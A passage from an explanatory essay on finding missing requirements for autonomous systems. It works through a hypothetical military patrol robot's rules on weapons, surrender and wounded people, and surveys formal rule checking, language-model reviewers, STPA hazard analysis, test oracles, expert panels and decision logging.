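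Eight people used an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC. Two were engineers, one was a doctor, and the others worked in law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. Kolyakov and colleagues report that the group wrote 233 rules and found 40 problems. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports nine case studies with the same number of rules but 62 problems, perhaps because of a different counting method. On either count, careful people made a fair number of mistakes that they did not spot while writing. Neither figure measures how many rules they failed to think of.

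Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the program's explanations, which had buried users in irrelevant values, and tried the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each of them resolved problems from two case studies with the old version and from two others with the new one. All four were faster with the new version. The average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by about 43%, and the average for an insufficiency fell by about 52%. (They don't give the unit of time, so only the proportions are meaningful.)

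The trial had only four people and used different cases for each version, so it is weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The new version also completes words automatically, which would have saved some time by itself. Because the trial compared two versions of one program, it can't show whether lawyers find more with the program than by hand. For insufficiency, the new version lists existing rules that may be relevant, which helped when there were only a few. In a case about forest protection it listed nine, and users found this little better than reading the whole set.

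### The rifle overhead

The patrol robot's problem with surrender can now be written as a conflict between the developers' original weapon rule and the surrender rule that a lawyer has added.

```
Weapon rule:
when PersonSeen and holdingWeapon then SendFlag within 2 seconds

Surrender rule:
when PersonSeen and surrendering then not SendFlag within 60 seconds
```

A man comes out of a doorway with his rifle held above his head. The robot detects him, and the weapon and surrender measures are both true. The weapon rule requires a flag within the next two seconds, but the surrender rule forbids one for the next sixty, so the robot must break one of them. A checker can find this conflict without any information about surrender, because the rules allow both measures to be true at once.

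The obvious repair is an exception to the weapon rule:

```
Weapon rule, revised:
when PersonSeen and holdingWeapon then SendFlag within 2 seconds
unless surrendering then ReportSurrender within 2 seconds
```

If an armed man walks towards the patrol, the words after "then" in the last line ensure that the operator receives a different message and can look at him. Without those words, the robot might send no message.

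The repair doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose a second man appears ten seconds later and points a rifle at the soldiers. The weapon rule requires a flag, but the surrender rule still forbids flags for another fifty seconds, because it doesn't limit the ban to the first man. The lawyer certainly meant it to apply only to him, but would probably never have thought to write that down. Somebody has to rewrite the rules so that each applies to one person at a time.

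The sixty seconds are also a problem if the first man is only pretending to surrender. Even if he attacked the patrol, the robot would have to stay silent until the minute was up. The engineers could add a separate hostile-act warning, which the surrender rule doesn't ban. The checker would then report no conflict, but only because it treats a flag and a warning as unrelated. If both appear on the operator's screen as the same red triangle, the soldiers will react to them the same way. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the SLEEC checkers available at the time assumed that all the capabilities in the rules were independent.

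The repair also creates a new problem, because the revised rule uses the measure "surrendering" and the robot's two-label classifier can't detect surrender. Somebody must build that ability. If the measure is wrongly true, the patrol gets a surrender report about an attacker, and if it is wrongly false, the man gets flagged as before.

Assadi and Inverardi have a similar difficulty with the term "highly distressed", and propose scoring such terms between 0 and 1 using several signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Raised arms and a rifle held by the barrel could each contribute to a score for surrender. This would make the judgement explicit, but someone would still have to choose the weight of each sign and the threshold.

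The man may also step out with the rifle at his side and raise it in surrender four seconds later. By then the robot has already correctly flagged him, and the surrender rule only prevents it from sending another flag, so the first one stays on the screen. No rule conflicts with any other, so the check for conflicts can't reveal that the update from the candidate list is missing.

### Concerns that nobody has stated

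The check for insufficiency is the only one of the four aimed at missing rules, so it matters what it needs in order to work. Somebody must first write down a concern, meaning an undesirable behaviour. If R is the set of rules and C is the concern, the program asks whether

R and C

can both be true of some sequence of events. If they can, it prints an example, and the group knows that the rules are too weak. If they can't, the rules are sufficient to prevent *that* behaviour.

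Suppose the group enters the concern that the robot flags someone who is surrendering. Once the rules apply to one person at a time, the program finds no such case, and everyone is satisfied. The patrol then comes across a man who has been shot, lying against a wall with a rifle across his chest and one hand on it, too badly hurt to lift his arms. Because he is holding a weapon and is not surrendering, the robot flags him in under two seconds, in compliance with every rule.

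The law protects a wounded person as it protects one who surrenders, but nobody had entered a concern about the wounded. The program checks whether the requirements are sufficient only against concerns that somebody has stated, so it would report neither an error nor a missing requirement. Once somebody writes "the robot flags a person who is incapacitated", the program can produce this example.

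The check for excessive restriction also needs a statement from outside the rules. In the care robot example, it exposed a forgotten group, unconscious users, because somebody had already said that the robot must be able to get help for a person who doesn't respond.

Calinescu and colleagues recognise this difficulty, citing Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They call for formal criteria for deciding when a set of rules is good enough. For now, the tester's best source of concerns is the candidate list, which does mention people who collapse. The program then follows each stated concern through every combination of rules, a task that is tedious by hand but easy for software.

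### Language models as reviewers

Language models are trained on the Geneva Conventions, or at least on a lot of text about them, so a model might mention the wounded when nobody on the team does. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (April 2025), a research roadmap, listed using language models to identify missing requirements as an open challenge. Several later studies are relevant, although most test something slightly different.

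The most careful measurement is of requirements that are already written. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models thirteen requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model judged every requirement against nine criteria, such as whether it was unambiguous, and repeated this a hundred times. The researchers compared the answers with those of three human evaluators.

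In a typical run, GPT-5 found about 14 of the 30 problems that the evaluators had found (47%) and raised about 21 false alarms (24% of the cases where they saw no problem). Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the problems and raised false alarms in 11% of the cases without one. The abstract combines GPT-5's 47% with Opus 4.7's 11%, as if one model had achieved both. GPT-5.5, though newer than GPT-5, found only 30% of the problems.

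Opus 4.7 never detected an unnecessary requirement, and it missed most of those that misrepresented the need behind them. Depending on the run, it missed anywhere from none to all of the problems with incomplete individual requirements. The models received short instructions without examples, and the test used only thirteen requirements, so a better set-up might produce considerably better results. The newest models tested date from April 2026.

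Using a language model does not always help people find flaws in requirements. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students look for flawed wording in the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without it. The students identified flaws less accurately with ChatGPT and were no faster. Students who used ChatGPT first also improved less between the two sessions. The students were beginners and the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so experienced testers with current models may get different results.

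Two tests on other material are more informative about things that are missing altogether. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers asked models to correct lists of acceptable answers to questions, after adding two wrong answers to some lists and deleting two right ones from others. The smallest model caught 71% of the wrong answers but restored only 10% of the deleted ones. A model ten times as large restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unjustified additions for each list that was already correct. These are modest open models, but a frontier model also had more trouble with omissions than with wrong answers once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

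*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical notes written by AI. At a tolerable rate of false alarms, the best method caught just over a third of the notes with omissions. An omission in a note should be easier to find than a missing requirement if the reviewer can compare the note with a record of the consultation, because nobody has a full record of what the patrol robot should do.

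Models can also write a list of requirements from scratch, which a tester could compare with the developers' list. *LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) tried this with four models and a small web application. Claude's descriptions of the application's workflows covered more of the reference version than the other models' did, but they also included a lot of redundant material. Some of Claude's additions were useful, such as reminding a caretaker about unhandled requests.

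False alarms are hard to interpret because researchers count a suggestion as false if it isn't in their reference list, and that list may have gaps. *ReqSeek* (2026) describes a program that picks out the sentences in a document that state requirements. When its developers inspected 71 apparent false alarms from two documents, they found that 45 were real requirements that the original labels had omitted. A tester might use such a program to search a concept of operations for requirements missing from the specification.

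Language models therefore reduce the problem that checks cover only stated concerns, but they don't remove it. They are useful for suggesting concerns despite their false alarms, since a lawyer and a sergeant can reject five bad ideas in a few minutes. Their detection rates are too low to establish that a set of requirements is complete, so a model's failure to find gaps is weak evidence that there are none. Given the students' results, it is probably wise for testers to finish the interviews and their own list before using a model to look for what they have left out. If the model's output includes the wounded, somebody can write the concern in a minute and run the check.

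## Finding missing requirements through hazard analysis

The rule checker could produce the case of the wounded man only after somebody entered a concern about him. Interviews, treaties and language models can all supply concerns, but none guarantees that the right one comes up. Hazard analysis is more methodical. Analysts start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to the behaviour that could cause it, even if no document mentions that behaviour.

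The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates the advantage over reading documents. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, the lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground, which it detected with sensors on the legs. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements left them out, perhaps because nobody planned to have the software running by then. The programmers started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (NASA never recovered the craft, so this is the most probable explanation, not a proven one.)

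A reviewer who compared the program with its requirements would have found little wrong, because the engines stopped when the sensors indicated a landing. An analyst who starts from the hazard "the engines stop while the lander is still in the air" has to ask what could make the software stop them, and the leg sensors are an obvious place to look.

Nancy Leveson, who helped create the completeness criteria for written requirements, also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this, in which no part breaks. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the system's control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

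### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of secret information. It can include harms outside the usual engineering sense of safety, such as harm to an enemy's wounded, if a stakeholder identifies them as losses. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings, and that designers have some control over. For example, designers can influence whether soldiers get a warning before they meet a gunman, even though they can't control whether he is there.

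For the patrol robot, the system includes the operator and the soldiers as well as the machine.

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Death or injury of a soldier in the patrol | The soldiers come within sight of an attacker without a warning |
| Death or injury of someone the law protects, such as a civilian or a person who is surrendering or wounded | The patrol treats a protected person as a threat |
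| A wounded person goes without care | The patrol passes a wounded person and nobody notices |

The loss concerning care has a legal basis, because the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to search for and collect the wounded, including enemy wounded.

The analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint, which is that somebody in the patrol must notice any wounded person it passes. Neither the developers' single requirement nor any of the tester's ten candidate requirements covers this. One candidate requires the robot to send an update if a person it has flagged collapses, but the robot would never flag an unarmed woman lying in a doorway.

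### The control structure

The analysts then draw a diagram of who directs whom, with control actions running down the page and feedback running up. The commander gives orders to the operator, who moves and adjusts the robot and warns the soldiers. Each controller, human or software, has responsibilities and a "process model", its picture of whatever it controls.

The diagram helps analysts find missing information. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's brake controller, which has to pulse the brakes during a skid. It needs a signal, such as wheel speed, to detect the skid. If the analysts make the patrol robot's operator responsible for noticing the wounded, the operator needs to know about people who are lying still. The robot can send only threat flags, so the design lacks a message to report these people.

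Strictly, a flag is probably feedback, since the robot informs the operator and has no authority over anyone. But soldiers act on flags, so analysing them as control actions is reasonable. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two rarely affects the results, because analysts also look for missing and late feedback when they work out the scenarios.

### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't provide it, provides it when it shouldn't, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Analysts have to state the context in which an action is unsafe, because a flag that would save a patrol in one situation could lead to a wounded man's death in another.

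*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for turning each kind of unsafe control action into a constraint. The controller *shall* send a command in situations where not sending it is dangerous, and *shall not* send it where sending it is dangerous. For problems of timing or duration, the constraint sets a number of seconds within which the controller must send the command or stop sending it.

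The table applies this to one action, "flag this person as a possible threat". It assumes the robot has one camera, which it can turn.

| Category | Unsafe control action | Constraint | On an earlier list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The robot sends no flag for a gunman while its camera follows a man who has surrendered | Keep searching the street while watching one person, or report which part is out of view | No |
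| Provided | The robot flags a wounded man with a rifle across his chest | Do not flag a person who appears unable to fight; report them as possibly wounded | Partly: a candidate covers people who collapse after a flag |
| Too late | The flag arrives when the soldiers are already in view | Leave time for the operator to review the evidence | Yes |
| Wrong order | A delayed flag arrives after the update reporting that the man has dropped his rifle | Order messages by when the robot took the picture | No |
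| Too long | The flag stays on the screen after the man raises his hands | Update the flag | Yes |
| Too short | The flag disappears when the gunman steps behind a van | Keep the flag, with his last known position, while he is out of sight | No |

The candidate requirement about surrender helped create the problem of the unseen gunman. It requires the robot to keep watching anyone who raises their hands, and a robot with one camera has to look away from everyone else to do so. The legal requirement is still right, but a second requirement is needed to protect the soldiers.

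If the wounded man still has his hand on the rifle, the constraint about him conflicts with the developers' weapon rule, just as the lawyer's surrender rule did.

### Loss scenarios

In the final step, analysts ask why a controller would do something unsafe. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft trying to land with little fuel. Its software aborts the landing because it calculates that the crosswind is too strong. The calculation relies on how far the aircraft was slipping sideways at altitude, because the designers had considered a crosswind measurement redundant. The remote operator has a report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable, so he expects the aircraft to land and does not order it to land in time. Both responses are reasonable given the information available to each. The missing requirements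 are to give the aircraft the wind conditions at the runway and to warn the operator before the aircraft aborts.

The patrol robot might flag the wounded man because its classifier has only two labels, so the developers would have to add a third. Or it might detect the rifle from 40 metres away but not the injury, so it would need to view him from closer range.

Analysts also consider safe actions that somebody fails to carry out properly. Suppose the robot reports the man as possibly wounded, and the operator tells the soldiers by radio, "Man with a rifle, on the left." The software has worked correctly, but the soldiers don't hear that the man may be wounded. To prevent this, somebody has to write a standard phrase for the radio call and train operators to use it. A tester who looked only at the software specification would have no reason to think of this requirement.

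### A neural network in flight

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron let a neural network fly an XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft in the military's largest size class. The network's developers had trained it in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The network commanded the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and load factor, which determines how hard it pulls up or turns. A crewed aircraft flew nearby to observe.

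The aircraft had already been through the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, according to the abstract reprinted in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. A team then applied STPA before the flight test. Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer in the squadron, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, report three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. They recommend inviting the test team, the operators and specialists in the system.

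Without trying to explain the network, the team assumed that it could do anything at any time and asked whether the surrounding protections would be enough. One of these protections was a set of limiters that cut each of the network's commands back to a permitted range. The limiters did not prevent dangerous combinations of commands that were each within limits. They also checked each command without reference to earlier ones, so the network could have swung the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding a limit.

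A second protection switched the network off if the aircraft flew outside set limits on speed and altitude. The limits were hard to change, so testers would have had to fly to the real ones to check that it worked. The design lacked a requirement for adjustable limits, which only a tester was likely to want. The team also found that "autonomy mode" on the remote pilot's display did not always mean that the network was flying, which could have left the pilot unsure who was in control. Even the scripted manoeuvre for safely handing the aircraft back to the pilot introduced unforeseen risks.

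The Department of Defense credits the team with finding 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Bowers and Thomas explain that some problems needed stopgap fixes because the design was already settled. Changing a procedure can make a test safer, but the requirement may still be missing from the design when the aircraft reaches its users.

The case is good evidence that the mandated assessments had left serious gaps, and that a team using STPA could find some of them in about two weeks of work. It is much weaker evidence that the team found them because it used STPA. Another group of experts might have found many of the same issues by spending eleven days asking what could go wrong, and there was no such group for comparison. The count also doesn't show how many issues the team missed, or how many of the 50 would ever have caused an accident.

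### Two other evaluations

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes something closer to a controlled comparison. Specialists from NASA, the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with in-service problems that neither group had known about. The specialists had found real flaws in design, requirements and operations that the other teams had overlooked.

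This is fairly strong evidence that STPA can find real omissions, because the known problems were withheld. But the organisers used systems whose problems had been found in service, so the comparison probably favoured any new method over the old ones. Thomas was also evaluating a method he had helped develop.

In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, Julian McCafferty and Ryan Bumgardner, both new to STPA, describe using it on a remotely piloted model Airbus A320 that has six electric propellers. They analysed 33 control actions and identified 73 ways those actions could be unsafe. An indicator on the operator's display showed that the automatic guidance was healthy but not whether it was in control, which is almost the same gap as in the XQ-58A. They cite the earlier study, so they may have been looking for this gap.

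That finding suggests another requirement for the patrol robot. One candidate requirement is that the operator can easily tell when the radio link is lost. But the screen is empty both when the link is lost and when the radio works but the classifier has stopped, so the robot should also report whether it is still searching.

### Comparison with failure mode analysis

Engineers more often use failure mode and effects analysis. They list the system's parts, how each part can fail, and how each failure affects the rest of the system. For the patrol robot, they would consider a cracked lens, a flat battery and a dead radio. They could also include a classifier that outputs the wrong label, but the analysis would still miss the case of a wounded man holding a rifle, because "armed" is the right label for him and no part has failed.

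Leveson and Thomas argue that studying a system's parts separately works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, which is often not true of systems that depend on software and people. They claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and took much less time.

By contrast, STPA took McCafferty and Bumgardner significantly longer than the hazard analysis that flight testers normally do. They also found it hard to identify particular hardware and software failures with STPA, and left those to a component failure analysis that their programme had already completed. The usual flight test analysis is not the same as failure mode analysis, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other. A tester looking for missing requirements should probably begin with STPA, but somebody still has to analyse component failures,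 such as a cracked lens.

### Analysing the human and the machine early

Hobbs et al. (2022) applied STPA to an uncrewed wingman with a neural network autopilot to identify safety constraints. They did this while developing a backup system to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, so a missing requirement could still change the design.

Analysts can also study failure modes in the exchanges between people and machines. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose mapping how the person and the machine each observe, interpret, decide and act, and marking every point where information passes between them. At each point, analysts ask, for example, whether the machine's output is accurate, whether a small change in input would alter it a lot, and how it conveys uncertainty.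 They also ask whether the person might use the output in a way the designer didn't intend, or stop using it.

In one example, software at an imaginary airport recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the air traffic controller may learn to ignore it, or may follow it without understanding it.

The question about small changes leads to a requirement for the patrol robot that is in neither the candidate list nor the STPA table. Suppose the robot flags people who score above 0.8 for "armed", and a man's score wavers between 0.79 and 0.81. His flag will flash on and off, and the operator may stop paying attention to it. The developers could prevent the flashing by having the flag appear at 0.8 and disappear only below 0.6, a remedy called hysteresis. Larwood and colleagues offer only a worked example, so it is unclear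 how much their questions would find in a real programme, but a team can ask the questions as soon as it has a diagram.

### The analysts and the losses they choose

The Department of Defense warns that the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise in the method and in the system. McCafferty and Bumgardner assumed that one component of their aircraft was a controller until its designers told them it was a network switch. Including designers and operators in the analysis helps catch mistakes like this. A programme could also have two teams analyse the same robot separately, which would show how much their results differ and give some basis for estimating what both had missed.

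STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it gives limited help to a manager who can afford only five of twenty fixes, though the manager can rank the constraints by the losses they prevent. Leveson and Thomas distrust the usual probability estimates. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it useful to set probabilities aside, because nobody could dismiss an unsafe action by saying that the operator would never do it. Setting them aside seems right for finding missing requirements, since the robot needs a rule for wounded people however rarely it meets them.

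The choice of losses is a more serious limitation. If nobody had listed a wounded person going without care as a loss, the analysts would have had no reason in the later steps to ask about the woman in the doorway. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they exclude and to revise earlier steps as they learn more. McCafferty and Bumgardner added two hazards late in their analysis, including people's exposure to moving propellers and high electrical power. But injury was already on their list of losses, so they had a reason to look for ways it could happen.

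The best safeguard is probably to show the list to people outside the programme before the analysis continues. It is only a few lines long and takes no technical knowledge to understand, so a military lawyer, a medic and someone who has lived in an area with foreign patrols could each read it and say what they would add.

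## Finding missing requirements by running the system

Hazard analysts can consider only the streets and people they imagine. When testers send the patrol robot down a real street, it may do something nobody anticipated, but someone still has to notice that the behavior was wrong.

In an ordinary test, testers use the requirement to decide what counts as wrong. Suppose a role-player steps out with a rifle held above his head, and the robot flags him after 1.4 seconds. The only written requirement allows two seconds, so the test software logs a pass. The testers then count the run as evidence that the robot works, even though it exposed a missing requirement.

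### Testing without an oracle

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an observed behaviour was right or wrong. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) points out that some programs with complicated output, such as search engines, lack the oracle that testers commonly assume is available, and that it can be immensely difficult to decide whether an autonomous system has met even its specified requirements. Researchers call this the oracle problem. It is worse for a tester looking for missing requirements, because the usual oracle is the set of written requirements, which doesn't include the missing ones.

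Testers can check some behaviour automatically without a full specification by using a "partial" oracle. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names two influential methods that provide one. In metamorphic testing, the tester compares the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a simulator could show the robot a man in a blue jacket and then the same man in a green one. If his "armed" score drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct score. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two programs, or to two trained copies of a classifier, and looks at the cases where they disagree.

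Neither method would reveal the problem in the case of the man holding the rifle over his head. Both detect inconsistent behavior, and the robot flags him whatever he is wearing. Any accurate copy of the classifier would also flag him, because its only labels are "armed" and "unarmed".

A simulator may come with a built-in oracle. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, implemented three types of available oracle and found that they could rank the same driving software significantly differently. A tester who uses the built-in oracle therefore adopts someone else's definition of good driving, perhaps without having examined it.

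An automatic oracle for self-driving cars typically labels each simulated drive safe or unsafe. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) describes using virtual reality to study how people judge such tests, and cites earlier research in which computed measures of quality correlated meaningfully with human opinion. This supports the measures in general, but even with a strong correlation, a few drives can meet every measure and still alarm everyone who watches them. Testers looking for missing requirements should examine those drives.

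### People as judges

Armed forces already use expert judgement to assess people. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes how experts certify tactical skill. When a student makes a questionable decision, the experts ask for an explanation and judge the reasoning, because what they can observe directly is not a reliable enough guide. Porter and colleagues also want lawyers and philosophers to help design measures for outcomes such as friendly fire, civilian harm and escalation.

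For the patrol robot, the tester could show recorded runs to an operator, a former scout, a military lawyer, a medic and an interpreter who has lived alongside foreign patrols. Each independently writes down whether the robot behaved acceptably and why. They shouldn't see the test software's verdict, since a "pass" would influence them.

It also helps to stop the film at the moment the robot acts. The judges can then base their decision on what the robot could have detected, much as courts judge commanders on the information they had. Afterwards the judges watch the whole scene through other cameras, because the robot's own video won't show a gunman who was never in front of its camera. Porter and colleagues say that testers often fail to record enough for this kind of review, particularly in operational tests that last for days. To check a system's report of a tank in some trees at 13:09,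 testers need to know where every tank on the range was at that time.

Suppose a man puts down his rifle and walks through a gate into a courtyard, and the robot follows to keep him in view. The lawyer and the scout approve because someone should keep watching a man who may be surrendering. The interpreter objects because strangers do not enter a family's courtyard uninvited, a rule nobody had put on any list, and because the man's brothers might come out armed.

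A majority vote would have lost the interpreter's objection. The tester should instead find out why the judges disagree.

| Why the judges disagree | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| They noticed different things | Only the medic saw blood on the man's sleeve | Shows the scene again from another camera |
| Some of them know a rule that the others don't | The interpreter knows the custom about courtyards | Looks for the rule's source and adds a candidate requirement |
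| There is no settled rule | The scout would flag local police and the lawyer would not | Takes the question to somebody with authority to decide |
| A judge is inconsistent | The operator approves a run on Monday and rejects it on Thursday | Repeats some recordings to measure how often this happens |

Porter and colleagues urge "extreme caution" when testers declare a correct answer to a question on which people disagree, such as how much collateral damage is acceptable. A tester who picks an answer just to complete the score sheet replaces an unwritten requirement with an arbitrary one. Agreement can also be misleading, since five sergeants from the same regiment may all overlook the courtyard.

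### Comparison with human crews

Testers can also send human scouts through the same staged street and compare their behavior with the robot's. If eight out of ten scouts slow down outside a school and the robot doesn't, the testers ask the scouts why. They may say that children run out into the street. They may never have mentioned this in an interview because they slow down without thinking about it.

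A difference is only a reason to ask a question. Porter and colleagues point out that a decision no human would have made can still be a good one. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, adds that new tactics discovered through machine learning may improve performance but make the system harder for operators to accept. It recommends placing operators with the developers early, when changes are cheaper. (Using human results as a pass mark is a separate matter.)

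Testers can learn just as much from what instructors don't test in people. Porter and colleagues give the example of a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test. The examiner briefly checks the candidate's eyesight and assumes that the candidate wants to stay alive. Nobody can assume that a self-driving car sees well or wants to stay alive. Similarly, an instructor probably never tests whether a scout can recognise his own comrades or tell that someone lying in a doorway may need help. A tester can go through the scouts' qualification test and list everything the instructors assume.

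The comparison has limits. Scouts on a test range know that nobody will shoot at them, so they may be less careful than on a real patrol. They also share habits, so all ten might walk past the woman in the doorway, and then the comparison wouldn't show that the robot should have reported her.

Reaching the destination is a poor measure of any single decision, since a patrol can arrive safely despite a bad one or fail despite a good one. Porter and colleagues recommend also measuring progress along the way, as an American football coach looks at yards gained as well as the final score. On a patrol, testers could record when the operator opens a picture and where the soldiers point their weapons. If three soldiers aim at a shopkeeper after a flag, the panel should see that run even if the patrol arrived safely.

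### Scenarios that provoke surprises

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with ten possible settings each produce ten billion combinations. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can alter the output. Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run, and how they choose affects which missing requirements they find.

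Testers can find missing requirements by letting operators use the robot without a script. The department recommends a similar approach called experimentation, in which the requirements may be "fluid or nonexistent", although it leaves this out of its list of methods for dealing with poor requirements. The test plan has objectives that begin with "Explore", and the success criteria can change during testing. The department also suggests adding separate safety software that takes over when a system leaves its permitted limits, so that testers can try more adventurous things.

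People given free play tend to find uses that the designers never planned. The department's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Similarly, soldiers might leave the patrol robot beside a prisoner to watch him. The robot would flag every armed guard who passed but send no alert if the prisoner collapsed. Free play is less likely to produce rare events, so a month of it might not include a surrender.

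An adversarial team ordered to defeat the system might put broomsticks in twenty windows to fill the operator's screen with false flags, then approach from the other side. The department warns that such tests depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. The team also has no reason to play a wounded man or a mother looking for her son. A tester could ask a second team to act as people who want no trouble, and reward them for every problem the robot causes them.

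In randomised simulation, software varies the light, the weather, the positions of people and the faults in the sensors, within ranges that the testers set. This produces combinations that testers would be unlikely to think of, such as low sun, a wet road and a man half hidden by a pushchair. But if the simulator has no model of a person lying down, no run will include one. Human judges would also need about 333 hours to watch 10,000 two-minute runs. Partial oracles can select the strangest runs for them, but the judges should also see a random sample, because runs that reveal missing requirements may look ordinary.

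Boundary search uses simulation more selectively. The software tries widely spaced settings, finds where the output changes fastest and runs more cases there. The search might show that the score for a man with a rifle falls from 0.9 to 0.3 between 30 and 33 metres, so a patrol crossing a large square would get no warning. The department notes that the models must be realistic enough for the method to work, and suggests using the results to decide where to test in the real world.

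Boundary search would probably miss the surrender. The simulated man's score might stay at 0.94 as he lifts his rifle from his shoulder to above his head. The software would then find no boundary and search elsewhere, even though the robot's behaviour ought to change at that point. A tester can reverse the search by listing changes that would matter to a soldier, such as a dropped weapon, raised hands or a fall, and looking for any that don't change the robot's output. The list has to come from people or from a hazard analysis. The unsafe control actions identified in a hazard analysis also make good test scenarios.

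Finally, testers can combine real and simulated forces. A real robot and operator on a range might share a network with four simulated robots and a simulated company of soldiers. This could reveal that the operator can handle flags from one robot but not from five at once. Porter and colleagues stress that systems that work well alone can behave unexpectedly together, and that human operators have usually compensated for a poor fit between them. For example, two patrol robots that both move to get a better view might block each other in an alley. One limitation of this method is that a simulated crowd only does what its programmers expected crowds to do.

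Stand-ins cause confusion even in live tests. Porter and colleagues describe an autonomous fighter that faces an American F-35 playing the part of an enemy aircraft. If the fighter doesn't attack, it may have malfunctioned or correctly recognised the F-35 as American. The patrol robot could ignore a role-player because it has detected that his rifle is rubber. Porter and colleagues suggest building systems that let testers change a label inside the software, so that the system treats a shipping container as a tank, for example.

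The department lists benefits and drawbacks for each of these methods but doesn't report how many missing requirements testers have found with them, so ranking them would be hard. For rare events with serious consequences, such as a surrender, scripting the scene is probably safest.

### Recording why the robot acted

In a test, a role-player lies down in the road and the robot stops two metres short of him. The judges approve, but the robot's internal records show that it stopped because its radio link had failed half a second earlier. It had no response to a person lying in its path, and might have driven into him if the radio had been working.

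The Department of Defense calls such records "cognitive instrumentation". At a minimum, the system stores what its sensors received and what it did. The records are more useful if they also include the steps in between, such as the label scores, the predicted path of each person and the rule that produced the action. Uber's car had recorded this kind of information, so investigators of the Tempe crash could reconstruct how the car kept changing its label for the woman.

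The recording must be automatic because, as Porter and colleagues explain, human notes leave out most of what affects a machine. An observer may write the same note, "man with rifle, sunny, 20 metres", about two runs that look the same to a person but differ in thousands of ways to the software. If the system has recorded its exact inputs, testers can replay a run and change one thing. In the example, they would restore the radio link and see whether the robot still stops.

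Records also help testers interpret unexpected successes and failures. Porter and colleagues want testers to be able to tell a brilliant decision from a lucky blunder, and a sound method that failed once from one that will keep failing. Lucky blunders are the most dangerous of these cases for a tester looking for missing requirements, because nobody investigates a successful run unless the records give them a reason to.

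It may be unclear which internal numbers in a single large neural network are worth recording. Porter and colleagues therefore prefer systems made of separate modules that pass each other results people can understand. The department acknowledges that recordings may still not explain a learned component and that the amount of data can be overwhelming. The records are also a security risk, because an enemy who reads them may learn how the system works, and one who alters them could corrupt its evaluation or later training.

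Some systems can explain their decisions in words, which Porter and colleagues consider desirable. A tester should compare the explanation with the recorded steps before trusting it. If the robot in the example had said "I stopped because a person was in the road", its explanation would have been convincing but wrong.

### Fielding the least risky function first

Some missing requirements cause problems too rarely to be found in any practical number of staged runs. If a problem comes up once in 10,000 encounters, 200 runs have only about a 2% chance of including it. A robot that passed 500 people a day in service would have about a 78% chance of meeting the problem within a month, but it is difficult to get that experience without letting the robot do harm.

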